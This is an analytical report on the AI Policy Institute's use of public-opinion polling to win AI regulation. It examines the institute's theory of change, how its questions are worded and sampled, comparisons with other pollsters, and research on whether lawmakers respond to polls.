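# The AI Policy Institute's strategy of using public opinion to win AI regulation

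## How does the AI Policy Institute expect polls to lead to regulation, and how has its plan changed?

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is an American nonprofit that polls voters about artificial intelligence and takes the results to journalists and members of Congress. Daniel Colson, an entrepreneur, launched it in August 2023. It aims to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI. AIPI believes that most Americans want the government to slow and regulate the technology, and that politicians who learn this will act on it. AIPI is a 501(c)(3) research and education charity. Colson also runs a sister organisation, the AI Policy Network (AIPN), which lobbies.

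Colson had earlier co-founded Reserve, a company offering financial services in countries with high inflation, and CampusPA, a personal assistant company. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that anonymous donors from the technology and finance industries paid for AIPI's start. Colson had been active in effective altruism, a charity movement that ranks AI catastrophe among its main concerns, but by then he was trying to distance himself from it. He told Matsakis that AIPI's focus was superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

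### The reasoning in 2023

A theory of change is an organisation's account of how it expects its work to bring about the result it wants. AIPI set out most of its own in the press release for its launch, the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. Put in order, the steps are these:

1. Most voters, in both parties, worry about AI and want the federal government to regulate it.
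2. Politicians who do not legislate risk being "behind the curve or out of touch with Americans".
3. Frequent polls show politicians where voters stand, and earn AIPI a hearing as an expert on AI safety.
4. Because a strong majority favours a slowdown, supporting one is in a politician's own interest.
5. Lawmakers then take up policies against the worst risks, with AIPI recommending what those policies should be.

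AIPI supplied evidence that voters were worried about AI but largely assumed the other steps in its argument. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters that July, 72% preferred slowing AI development and 8% preferred speeding it up. AIPI offered no survey of what lawmakers believed about their constituents, so the idea that lawmakers had misread the public was a guess, though a reasonable one. Nor did AIPI cite a case in which polling had moved Congress on a technical subject, and legislators who knew the numbers might still see no reason to act.

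Whether politicians have a reason to act on the polls depends largely on salience, which is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues. A House member whose constituents favour AI rules by a wide margin but vote based on prices and immigration would lose almost no votes by opposing the rules, while a company that opposed them might care a great deal. AIPI acknowledged in its launch release that AI was "currently less salient as a political issue than other topics" because its effects so far had been moderate. This acknowledgment comes directly after the release's sentence about politicians' incentives and considerably weakens it.

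AIPI expected AI to become more salient to voters as the technology spread, and it soon looked for evidence of this. In January 2024 it surveyed 1,021 voters, and the AI Policy Institute's *New Poll* reported that 76% would prefer a candidate who supported regulating AI to one who favoured a hands-off policy. In the same survey, 73% expected AI to become a more salient issue for them and 27% expected it to become less salient. Neither result is strong evidence of rising salience. People's guesses about what will influence their vote in a later election are weak evidence of what will. The candidate question described two politicians only by their views on AI, so it didn't measure how much AI matters to voters compared with other issues.

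Voters' worries about AI also differ from AIPI's. The launch release noted that public discussion had focused on job losses, and promised to focus instead on preventing catastrophe and extinction. A voter who wants AI regulated for fear of unemployment counts towards the majority, but may not want the particular rules AIPI would write. Voters who want rules may not trust the government to write them well. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), which first reported the first survey on 9 August, also cited a KPMG study in which only 49% of Americans had confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI.

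AIPI wrote that the field lacked an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion", and that it would be that organisation. Doing both is awkward, because a poll is useful in a congressional office when the staff believe the pollster found the opinion rather than manufactured it. An institute that says it intends to shape views gives them reason to doubt this. A more charitable reading is that AIPI wanted to make an existing worry more pressing. Colson complained in the release that many people did not know the government could set rules for AI, and telling them so might make the issue more important to them without changing which side they were on. But moving attention from jobs to extinction goes further than making an existing worry more pressing.

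Slingshot, the publicity firm that managed the launch, described a somewhat different mechanism. According to Slingshot's *The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute*, the firm regularly pitched AIPI's polls as exclusives to technology and political outlets, and responded quickly to news by sending reporters statements and polling data. Slingshot says the resulting coverage "created a permission structure for policymakers", meaning a set of reasons that lets someone take a position that would otherwise look risky. For example, a senator who leans towards regulating AI but fears looking hostile to innovation can point to an article showing that voters in both parties agree.

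Giving politicians permission to regulate requires less voter interest than pressuring them does. Pressure works only if a politician expects to lose votes by doing nothing, so voters must care strongly about the issue. Permission works on a politician who is already inclined to act but wants assurance that acting is safe, and a lopsided poll may provide that assurance even on an issue few people vote on. Permission also achieves less, because it doesn't move members who oppose regulation. AIPI's own release described pressure, but the case for its plan would have been stronger had it relied on permission. Slingshot says the permission structure came into being, but the firm is advertising its own services, and the evidence it lists is press coverage and meetings with congressional staff, not changed positions.

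### From a slowdown to a security agenda

By October 2023, AIPI had met two dozen lawmakers, it told Matsakis, and was planning to expand into formal lobbying. It also began using its polls to address the arguments lawmakers were hearing from opponents of regulation. The main one was that if the United States regulates its AI companies, China will overtake them.

In late June 2024 AIPI put that argument to 1,040 Americans and gave the results exclusively to TIME. Among both Democrats and Republicans, 75% preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Half of voters wanted the US to use its lead to impose safety restrictions and testing requirements that would stop any country from building a powerful AI system, while 23% wanted the US to build one as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over Beijing. 63%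 thought it should be illegal to export powerful models to potential adversaries. Colson took the results to mean that voters rejected both a halt to AI development and free rein for industry, and wanted "some third way".

The question's wording helped, because it described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. Someone who mainly wants to beat China could easily choose that answer, so the 75% combines people who fear the technology itself with people who fear it falling into the wrong hands. That makes the question an imprecise measure of the desire for caution, but it is shrewd persuasion because it gives politicians who are hawkish on China a way to support safety rules.

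AIPN took over the lobbying. Tax law limits how much a 501(c)(3) charity may lobby, so AIPN's registration as a social welfare organisation gives it far more freedom. Skyline Capitol's *Lobbying Registration* (2025) shows that the outside firm took on AIPN as a client from 15 April 2025. Its lobbyists included Chris Stewart, a House member until 2023, and the form gave their subject as awareness of transformative AI's possible benefits and dangers, including "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence". Legis1, a lobbying trade site, counted $349,000 in AIPN lobbying spending over the first three quarters of 2025, with $264,000 spent in-house and $85,000 on Skyline. Congress.wiki puts the Skyline total at $130,000 across four filings.

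Mark Beall became the most visible spokesman for both organisations, as president of AIPI and president of government affairs at AIPN. He had been a director for AI policy at the Pentagon, and he framed his agenda in terms of national security. His May 2025 talk, *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025), described two races. One is the contest with China for economic and military supremacy, which he wanted America to win. The other is the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual work, and then to superintelligence. He thought nobody could win this second race and that humanity could at best survive it.

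Beall's programme had three parts. "Protect" covered tighter export controls, better security at AI companies, military deterrence, and research into making AI systems do what people intend, with funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project. "Promote" covered faster adoption of AI by the armed forces, deployment of American AI among allies, deregulation, and new power plants and data centres. "Prepare" covered government testing of advanced models for weapons uses and loss of control, openness between the companies and the government, and a treaty with China on AGI. Beall also said Washington should have plans ready to nationalise AI development if it threatened the constitutional order.

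A voter who told YouGov in 2023 that AI should slow down would dislike much of what falls under "promote". More tellingly, the launch release treated lawmakers as political actors who would respond to incentives, whereas Beall thought they lacked information. He said many in Washington were unaware that AGI might arrive soon, or discounted it, partly because people worried about AI had long thought it dangerous to raise the subject there. His remedy was to give Congress and the executive branch "total situational awareness", and he did not mention polls or voters. One speech to technologists does not establish the institute's whole strategy, but public opinion is essential only for pressuring legislators, not for informing them.

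Some of Beall's later work had even less to do with voters. In April 2026 he went to Shanghai and Beijing with researchers from two other organisations to discuss the risk that humans lose control of advanced AI. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) argued afterwards in *Ahead of Beijing* that the two governments could work together on this risk.

### Polling the battlegrounds

AIPI continued to use electoral incentives. At the start of 2026, with congressional elections due that November, it moved from polling national samples to polling competitive districts and states, where politicians have most to fear from voters. AIPI's *New Polling* reported two online surveys. AIPI surveyed 2,830 likely voters from 17 to 21 January in ten House districts that either party might win, including Iowa's third, New York's seventeenth and Arizona's sixth. It surveyed another 3,969 from 2 to 8 February in eight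 states with competitive Senate races: Alaska, Georgia, Iowa, Maine, Michigan, Minnesota, North Carolina and Ohio.

In both the districts and the Senate states, 81% of voters supported regulatory guardrails on AI, while 8% in the districts and 6% in the states preferred no regulation. In the Senate states, 55% of voters were concerned about AI's risks and 19% were excited about its potential growth.

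These surveys fit the 2023 reasoning better than any national poll could, since a member in a close race has the strongest motive to heed constituents. But the headline results still don't measure salience. They show which side most voters take, not how many would switch their vote over it. AIPI's announcement also pooled the districts' results. If AIPI split the House sample evenly, each district had about 283 respondents, for a margin of error near six points before any weighting. That is enough to detect an 81% majority, but not to tell one district from another with much confidence.

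The AI Policy Institute also made its polls more demanding. Its national survey in June, reported in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), made respondents choose between stated positions on most policy questions and paired each option with its strongest objection.

### Staff, money and a new definition of success

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who had co-founded another Washington think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had by then become head of policy at both AIPI and AIPN. In *Peter Wildeford*, his mentor profile for the research training programme MATS, he describes AIPN's work as "advocacy around AI safety, especially in DC" and asks for help developing ideas for future policy windows. A policy window is a period, often after a shock, when Congress becomes willing to legislate on something it had been ignoring. On that view, the job is to have a bill ready when events make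 the issue more salient, which is another way to address the weakness AIPI had admitted in 2023.

In a 2026 funding appeal on the donation site Manifund, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) describes its mission as channelling public concern into effective governance. It lists its activities as educating federal lawmakers, engaging with the media and conducting polls, in that order. It defines success as a large increase in awareness of AGI and superintelligence, both in Congress and among the public, and claims substantial credit for the growing number of members of Congress who discuss them.

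Awareness is easier to observe than a law's effect on catastrophic risk, and an organisation with a handful of staff has a better chance of raising it. But raising awareness is still far from winning regulation. A member of Congress who comes to believe that superintelligence is near may conclude that America must build it first, which is the confusion of the two races that Beall had warned against. AIPI still uses the older reasoning elsewhere in the appeal, where it describes aligning political incentives through polls that show officials what voters prefer and media work that makes voters more aware.

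AIPI spent $1.12 million in 2025 and set a base budget of $3.87 million for 2026, about three and a half times as much. It plans to spend roughly 55% of that on core staff and 20% on legal costs, office space, travel and similar expenses. The remaining quarter, a little under $1 million, is for polling, research, events and convenings. When AIPI published its funding appeal, it held about $1.8 million and was still raising the rest.

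AIPI's largest disclosed backer is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for the investor Jaan Tallinn. The appeal lists two grants from the fund, of $200,000 and $1.435 million. These add up to $1.635 million, but AIPI gives the total as about $2.3 million. The $1.635 million figure is safer because the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* gives the same sum. Longterm Wiki's *General support of The AI Policy Institute* records a grant of $142,000 for the year before, so the fund's support grew more than tenfold in one round.

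### A new strategy, or a division of labour?

In 2023 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) said its mission was to channel how Americans feel about AI and "pressure lawmakers to take action". It repeated those words in its poll releases for at least ten months, including at the end of *New Poll* in June 2024, but had dropped them by late 2026. AIPI now calls itself "an independent research organization" that advances public understanding of powerful AI systems and works with policymakers, journalists and researchers so that their decisions rest on good evidence. On its homepage, it says it aims to inform the national conversation and ensure that "America leads in AI development" while managing the most serious risks. The page still displays the old finding that 82% of voters would rather slow AI down.

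Much of this looks like a division of labour, because the pressure continues through AIPN. Starr's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which AIPN filed in July, lists seven lobbyists, including two former members of the House and former aides to senior Democrats. Jeffrey Starr, who signed it, is also AIPI's chief operating officer. Colson founded and directs both organisations, and when AIPI released its battleground polls, it quoted Beall, under his AIPN title, on the need for legislation. A charity with a lobbying sister has good legal reasons to describe itself as a research body. "Independent" may fairly mean independent of the AI industry, but AIPI is not independent of the group that uses its polling in Congress.

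What the two organisations ask for has also changed, and the tax code does not explain that change. In 2023 AIPI wanted politicians to support "AI slowdown policies". The subjects in AIPN's 2026 report include export controls on chips, protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, evaluations of advanced models, federal money for research on controlling AI, and the monitoring of foreign AGI programmes. A disclosure form lists the bills that lobbyists discussed but not which side they took. Still, these subjects fit an organisation that is preparing the government for advanced AI, and several of the measures would not affect the pace of American development.

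AIPI's polls had turned in this direction before AIPN registered any lobbyists. In the first days of June 2024, when AIPI was still promising in its releases to pressure lawmakers, it asked 1,481 voters about keeping AI from adversaries, securing the most powerful models against theft, and protecting employees who leak safety concerns. Large majorities supported all three, and AIPN's lobbying list included closely related measures two years later.

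## Are voters as worried about AI as the institute's polls say?

Pollsters with no stake in AI safety find about as much worry about AI as AIPI does. But they find a wider gap between the parties, and AIPI's most lopsided policy results depend a good deal on how it worded the questions.

The AI Policy Institute began with the July 2023 YouGov survey of 1,001 voters, conducted online over four days. It reported that 72% wanted AI slowed, 62% were mainly concerned about AI, 21% were mainly excited, and 76% thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Voters favoured a federal agency to regulate AI by more than three to one, and Republicans by two to one.

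The AI Policy Institute wrote and ran its June 2026 survey itself, polling 1,007 likely voters over two days. Many of the policy questions were forced choices between two positions, with "not sure" as a third answer. Three of these questions compared three policies, two at a time. Respondents preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on building more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. On other questions, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 16% would bar states from regulating AI.

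### How the wording moves the results

Support for the ban was 63% in one of those questions and 21% in another, although AIPI described the ban in almost the same words both times. A forced choice shows which of two options people prefer, so support for either one depends on how appealing the other is. Supporters and opponents of a ban could therefore each truthfully quote a figure that helps their case.

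AIPI's questions about banning new data centres in the respondent's community show the same thing. When the alternative was to allow them with no AI-specific regulation, 57% chose the ban and 21% the data centres. AIPI then changed only the alternative, adding guardrails that could include safety requirements, transparency rules and retraining for workers. Support for the ban fell to 38%, and support for the data centres rose to 47%. On balance, about a fifth of voters had backed the ban only because they disliked the unregulated option more.

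AIPI concluded that voters most clearly oppose data centres without rules. But respondents may also choose whatever sounds like a compromise. The guardrails covered AI systems and workers' jobs, not a data centre's noise or electricity demand. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a University of Pennsylvania survey, asked adults simply whether they supported or opposed new data centres in their area. That summer, 61% were opposed and 14% in favour. AIPI's 38% is therefore a poor guide to how many people dislike the idea of new data centres.

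It is also unclear whether the same people answered all three data-centre questions. AIPI says it used split samples, in which different respondents see different versions of a question, for several topics. But its *AI Toplines* (2026), which give the full wording and results, list the three questions in a row with no separate sample sizes. If the same people answered all three, their earlier answers may have influenced the later ones. If different people did, each percentage has a wider margin of error than AIPI reports.

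The question's wording also helped produce the 78% to 8% result. Respondents could choose safety standards, described as keeping AI from creating bioweapons and evading human control, with no mention of costs. The alternative was no regulation, with all responsibility for illegal activity placed on users and no benefits mentioned. AIPI describes its forced choices as pairing each option with its strongest objection, but this question includes no objections. On other questions in the survey that did include critics' arguments, such as red tape and slower innovation, 71% supported mandatory safety tests before release, 65% a formal review process and 59% government testing for national security risks. The policies differ, so this isn't a clean test of the wording, but support of 60% to 70% for federal oversight is a safer estimate than support near 80%.

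The result on the off switch is less reliable. AIPI asked respondents whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement, and some people will agree with a statement whatever it says, a tendency called acquiescence bias. AIPI used this format for its three questions about human control, which produced three of its highest figures: 86% for the off switch, 84% for Congress addressing the risk of losing control, and 82% for not building AI smarter than humans until companies can show they can control it. None of the three mentions a drawback. The question about Congress also combines two claims, that the risk is serious and that Congress should deal with it, so a respondent who accepts only one of them has no good answer. AIPI could have estimated the bias by giving half the sample an opposite statement. Acquiescence alone is unlikely to turn a minority into 86%, but it could well add several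 points.

### A poll written with an opponent

AIPI let a critic help write the questions for one of its polls. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers of large AI models to adopt safety protocols, carry out audits and certify that they complied. Critics had objected to earlier polls showing wide support for the bill, so in September 2024 Colson designed a new one with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who opposed the bill. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reported the answers of 1,018 likely California voters.

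The first question described the bill, then gave the opponents' argument that it would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry, and the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In response, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. After hearing more arguments, 54% agreed more with the bill's supporters and 28% with its opponents. When the pollsters named prominent people and groups on each side, the figures were 48% and 33%.

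The lead shrank from 37 points to 26 and then to 15. The comparison is inexact, because the later questions asked which side people agreed with, not whether they backed the bill. The named critics included two prominent Democrats, Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed. Support fell more among Democrats, from 68% on the first question to 50% on the last, than among Republicans, from 53% to 47%, which suggests that the names mattered. A politician facing a real campaign over a bill should probably expect a lead closer to 15 points.

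AIPI did not compare these results with its earlier polls on SB 1047, which would have shown how much difference Ball's involvement made. Still, more respondents supported the bill than opposed it even when an opponent of the bill helped write the wording, which is better evidence than any poll AIPI wrote alone.

### Who answers the questions

Ball could not change the sample, which came from opt-in online panels like those AIPI used in 2026. These panels are made up of people who have signed up to take surveys, usually for a small reward. AIPI bought access through a marketplace called Cint Exchange, then weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks.

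AIPI reports a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a result near 50%, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), or about 3.1 points for 1,007 people. Weighting widens the margin because it counts some respondents more than others. A margin of 4.2 points corresponds to an effective sample size of roughly 545, meaning that AIPI's 1,007 respondents provide about as much information as 545 people drawn at random. Annenberg's statisticians make the same kind of adjustment, which gives their 1,320 respondents an effective sample size of about 790 and a margin of 3.5 points.

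The margins of error of 3.1 and 4.2 points cover only random sampling error, not bias in who joins a panel. If people who sign up for surveys differ from other voters in ways that the weights miss, a larger sample will shrink the margin of error without correcting the bias.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) left opt-in polls out of its comparison of AI surveys and gave an extreme example of how they can mislead. In a randomly recruited panel, the Pew Research Center found that 3% of Americans under 30 called the Holocaust a myth, compared with 20% in an opt-in poll. Careless respondents who agree with any statement they are shown could produce a result like that, and AIPI's three questions about human control also ask respondents whether they agree with a statement.

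Random recruitment also has a weakness, because most people decline to take part. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) reports a cumulative response rate of 7.4% for one survey, which accounts for both people who refused to join the panel and members who skipped the survey. But nobody can volunteer for such a panel, which removes one large source of bias.

AIPI paid YouGov in 2023 to repeat some of its questions with identical wording, and says the results were similar. This suggests that Cint's panels give much the same answers as YouGov's. But YouGov also relies on people who have signed up, so the comparison can't detect a bias that both share.

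### Mistakes in AIPI's summaries

AIPI publishes its full questions and results, so its summaries are easy to check, and some are wrong. Its 2023 launch release puts the share of voters who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe at 83% at the top and 86% further down. Its homepage gives the share who prefer to slow AI down as 82%, but the figure in the release was 72%, which was already a strong result. The homepage's figure for voters who want to speed AI up, 8%, matches the poll in the release, so the 82% looks like a copying error.

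The mistakes in the 2026 report make the parties look closer than they are. According to a chart heading, every oversight measure tested "clears 65%" among Republicans, but the same report puts their support for government-led safety standards at 61%. In the toplines, 62% of Republicans preferred mandatory government review to voluntary review, and 49% supported shared safety standards with other countries. AIPI also calls an 11-point difference over export controls the widest partisan gap in the study, but five of its other policy questions divided the parties by more. Asked to choose between a ban and no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban, a gap of 17 points. These mistakes don't overturn the main findings, but a congressional office that relied on the summary would think Republican voters more united behind regulation than they are.

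### What other pollsters find

AIPI's polls do not overstate general worry about AI. In June 2026, AIPI found that 56% of voters were more concerned than excited about AI and 18% were more excited than concerned. Pew Research Center (2026) asked adults a similar question later that month and got 52% and 9%. Pew's middle option, "equally concerned and excited", drew 37% of respondents, while AIPI's, "totally neutral", drew 19%. Roser compared five surveys with random samples and found more negative than positive views in every one, though the size of the gap varied with the wording and answer options.

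Other polls also support AIPI's finding on speed. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults that September, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. In February, the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had put those figures at 63% and 2%. Fear of extinction also turns up outside AIPI's polls. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac, whose interviewers call random telephone numbers, also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, not far below the 82% who told YouGov in 2023 that they didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI.

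Other pollsters also find majority support for regulating AI in general. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", a trade-off that AIPI's question about standards did not mention. Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In February and March, 65% said "too little", and in June and July 68% did, a change within sampling error. The share saying "too much" stayed at 8%.

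Because 1,241 people took both Annenberg surveys, four months apart, their answers help show whether people hold these opinions or make them up when asked. Their answers about AI's likely effect on the country correlated at 0.64 between the two surveys, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Their reports of how often they used AI correlated at 0.66. People's views of AI were about as steady as their accounts of their own habits, which would be unlikely if they were inventing answers on the spot.

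AIPI's account needs most correction on party differences. It calls them "negligible", but Republican voters are less alarmed than Democrats, though they mostly want safeguards too. AIPI seems right about keeping AI under human control, which AP-NORC found similar shares of Democrats and Republicans calling a high priority for the government. But 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, and in Annenberg's summer survey 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little. Some of that gap may reflect Democrats' opinion of the Trump administration. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) avoided that problem by asking about the risks themselves, which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called very serious.

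AIPI's largest demographic split is also doubtful. It found concern rising from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over, and only half of those under 35 preferred mandatory review of AI models to voluntary review. Annenberg found that adults under 30 were slightly more likely than those 65 and over to think the government had done too little, and much more likely to expect AI to harm the country (47% to 30%). However, Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported that older voters were more likely than those under 30 to think AI was moving too fast. The questions differ, and opt-in panels may represent young adults especially badly, so AIPI's age figures deserve little weight until someone repeats its questions with a random sample.

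Other pollsters' results only partly support AIPI's claim that voters prefer standards to a ban. When Quinnipiac offered four positions on the pace of AI development, 47% thought companies should slow down and 30% thought they should stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Slowing was more popular than stopping, as AIPI would expect, but support for a halt was higher than the 21% who chose a ban over standards in AIPI's poll. Quinnipiac also found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. AIPI's standards option covered both dangers, so the 78% support for it doesn't show how many voters share AIPI's particular worry about losing control.

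The evidence that voters support an off switch and a rule against building uncontrollable AI comes only from AIPI's questions, although AP-NORC's result on human control suggests that the sentiment behind them is real. When AIPI asked people to choose between government-led and company-led standards, 62% chose government-led and 24% chose company-led. AIPI did not ask whether they expected the government to do the job well, and in the Fox News poll, 63% lacked confidence that it could.

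The figure of 16% who would preempt state laws, meaning override them with federal law, also comes from AIPI alone. In the same poll, 20% would let states set their own rules, and 50% would let them regulate until Congress passes federal legislation. AIPI adds these two groups together to report that 70% want states to keep some authority. But the 50% could equally be added to the 16%, giving 66% who accept that federal rules may eventually replace state ones. When Annenberg asked who should take the lead on regulating AI, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were unsure. AIPI's result is good evidence that voters oppose blocking state laws while Congress does nothing, but weak evidence that they oppose a federal law that sets its own standards and overrides the states'.

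## Do lawmakers act when they learn what voters think about AI?

American politicians often misjudge what their constituents want, as AIPI supposed in 2023. It is less certain that correcting politicians changes how they vote, and nobody seems to have tested either claim on AI policy.

### Do politicians misjudge the public?

*Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2017) reports an October 2014 survey that asked about 1,800 state legislators and candidates what percentage of people in their districts would agree with statements about guns, immigration, abortion and other issues. The paper compares their guesses with a survey of 56,200 Americans, large enough to estimate opinion in each district. Politicians of both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were. On average, they guessed that 48% wanted background checks for all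 gun sales, when 84% did, and that 39% wanted to ban assault rifles, when 57% did. The error was smaller on same-sex marriage, at seven points.

Politicians whose districts were more favourable to a policy tended to give higher estimates of support, but almost all the estimates were skewed in the same direction. Politicians in very competitive districts made the same mistake, which suggests that fear of losing an election does not by itself teach politicians what voters want, and that a pollster could help inform them.

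Broockman and Skovron suspected that the error came from who contacts politicians. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member's office, and they were especially likely to contact Republican politicians, who made the larger errors. In earlier decades, when the parties' supporters were about equally vocal, politicians showed no such bias. Broockman and Skovron warned that the bias could shrink or even reverse if different people started calling.

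Senior aides in Congress make similar errors. In August 2016, 101 of them, about a tenth of those invited, answered a survey about five policies that Congress had recently debated. Of these aides, 91% underestimated their constituents' support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Aides with long experience in Congress were no more accurate, and neither were those who worked for a member in a tight race. On each issue, aides who favoured the policy and aides who opposed it differed by 17 to 36 points in how far they misjudged support for it. Aides who relied more on business groups than on mass-membership groups also made larger errors, though that correlation can't show that the groups misled them.

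Unelected elites also assume that the public shares their views. In Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public*, Matt Grossmann interviews a researcher who found that this "false consensus effect" was large. The research gave less support to the idea of a general conservative lean.

None of these surveys asked about AI, and no published study seems to compare lawmakers' guesses about public opinion on AI with the real figures. In the closest study, *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023. They asked what officials expected from AI and its regulation, but not what officials thought their constituents wanted.

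The conservative lean may not carry over to AI, which divides the parties less than guns do, but lawmakers probably still project their own views onto voters. If so, lawmakers who favour AI rules already assume that the public agrees with them, and AIPI's polls mainly give new information to lawmakers who oppose rules, who least want to hear it.

### Does correcting them change anything?

The best evidence for AIPI's plan comes from New Mexico, where the legislature held a special session in the summer of 2008 to consider the governor's spending proposals. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the proposals and sent half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators sided with their constituents far more often than the rest did. Butler and Nickerson chose the recipients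 at random, so the two groups should otherwise have been alike.

One vote in one state legislature is a small basis for a general rule, as later work on the same data shows. In 2014 the political scientist Alexander Coppock reanalysed the experiment to see whether legislators had passed the results on to like-minded colleagues, and concluded that the total effect was nearly twice as large as Butler and Nickerson had estimated. Coppock (2017), in *Information Spillovers*, withdrew that conclusion because a coding error had treated all legislators as equally close to one another in ideology. With the error fixed, the best estimate was that receiving the results made a legislator 25 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 62.5 points less likely to 17.5 points more likely.

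That interval includes zero effect. This doesn't refute Butler and Nickerson, because Coppock's model was built to find spillovers and this estimate combines districts that liked the bill with districts that didn't. If legislators followed the polls, the effects of favourable and unfavourable results would partly cancel out. Still, the New Mexico evidence that polls sway legislators comes from a small number of votes.

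Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, tried to inform far more politicians, with much less effect. In two field experiments, they invited 2,346 sitting legislators to open an online dashboard showing what their constituents thought, based on the 2016 edition of the survey that Broockman and Skovron used. Despite extensive outreach, 11% looked at it in the first experiment and 2.3% in the second. Those who looked were no more accurate about their constituents' opinions.

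Several differences between the experiments could explain why their results differ. The New Mexico researchers sent legislators their results, whereas Kalla and Porter's legislators had to look them up. That accounts for the low readership, but not for the readers' failure to learn. The New Mexico results also concerned fairly new proposals that the legislators were about to decide on, while the dashboard covered prominent national issues on which most politicians had already taken a side. The researchers also measured different things. A legislator can vote differently after reading a poll and be unable to recall the number a few months later, so the two findings don't strictly contradict each other. Kalla and Porter also had so few readers that they could have missed a modest improvement in readers' knowledge.

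AIPI's work resembles the New Mexico experiment in some ways. AI is a newer issue than guns or abortion, many lawmakers have no fixed position on it, and AIPI takes its results to their offices. But most of its polls are national and come out when no vote is near. Among the congressional aides surveyed in 2016, 76% of Democrats and 86% of Republicans said that opinion in their own constituency was important when they advised their member, while 20% and 33% said the same of national opinion. AIPI's battleground surveys of early 2026 come closer to measuring constituency opinion, but AIPI pooled the results from its ten House districts, and Butler and Nickerson surveyed nearly four times as many people in New Mexico as AIPI did in all ten.

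Congressional offices also rarely poll constituents on specific issues, senior aides said in interviews in 2017. Instead, they logged calls, letters and emails in a database and counted how many came in on each side. In an experiment within the 2016 survey, aides said they would be more likely to tell their member about letters on a bill if the office had received 20 rather than two, and less likely if the letters all used similar wording. Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a few dozen calls from constituents changed how legislators voted. An office that has logged only three letters about AI may reasonably conclude that most people in an 81% majority don't care much about the issue.

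### How much voters mind

Few voters rank AI among their top concerns, even among those who think it likely to cause human extinction. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the online magazine The Argument ran from 29 May to 3 June. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI in their top two. The remaining two percentage points or so, around one in thirteen of those who thought extinction likely, did rank it there.

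If about two points of the 6% who ranked AI expected extinction, then roughly two-thirds of the voters who cared most about AI did not, though rounding makes this figure imprecise. Most of these voters were presumably worried about something else, such as jobs or electricity bills. A lawmaker could satisfy them without doing anything about superintelligence.

The headline's "don't care" is too strong, since a voter may care a good deal about the issue they rank third. The low ranking also suggests that many people who say AI would probably kill everyone aren't firmly convinced of it, because someone who was would be unlikely to rank two other issues higher. Either way, politicians have little to fear from these voters yet.

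By the autumn AI had become more important to voters. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans to choose the five issues on which the president and Congress should focus:

| Month | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% |
| August 2026 | 11% |
| September 2026 | 16% |
| October 2026 | 21% |

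The October figure put AI level with crime and taxes, but far behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%). It isn't comparable with The Argument's 6%, because more issues fit in a top five than in a top two. In Navigator's polls, though, AI's share grew more than any other issue's that year.

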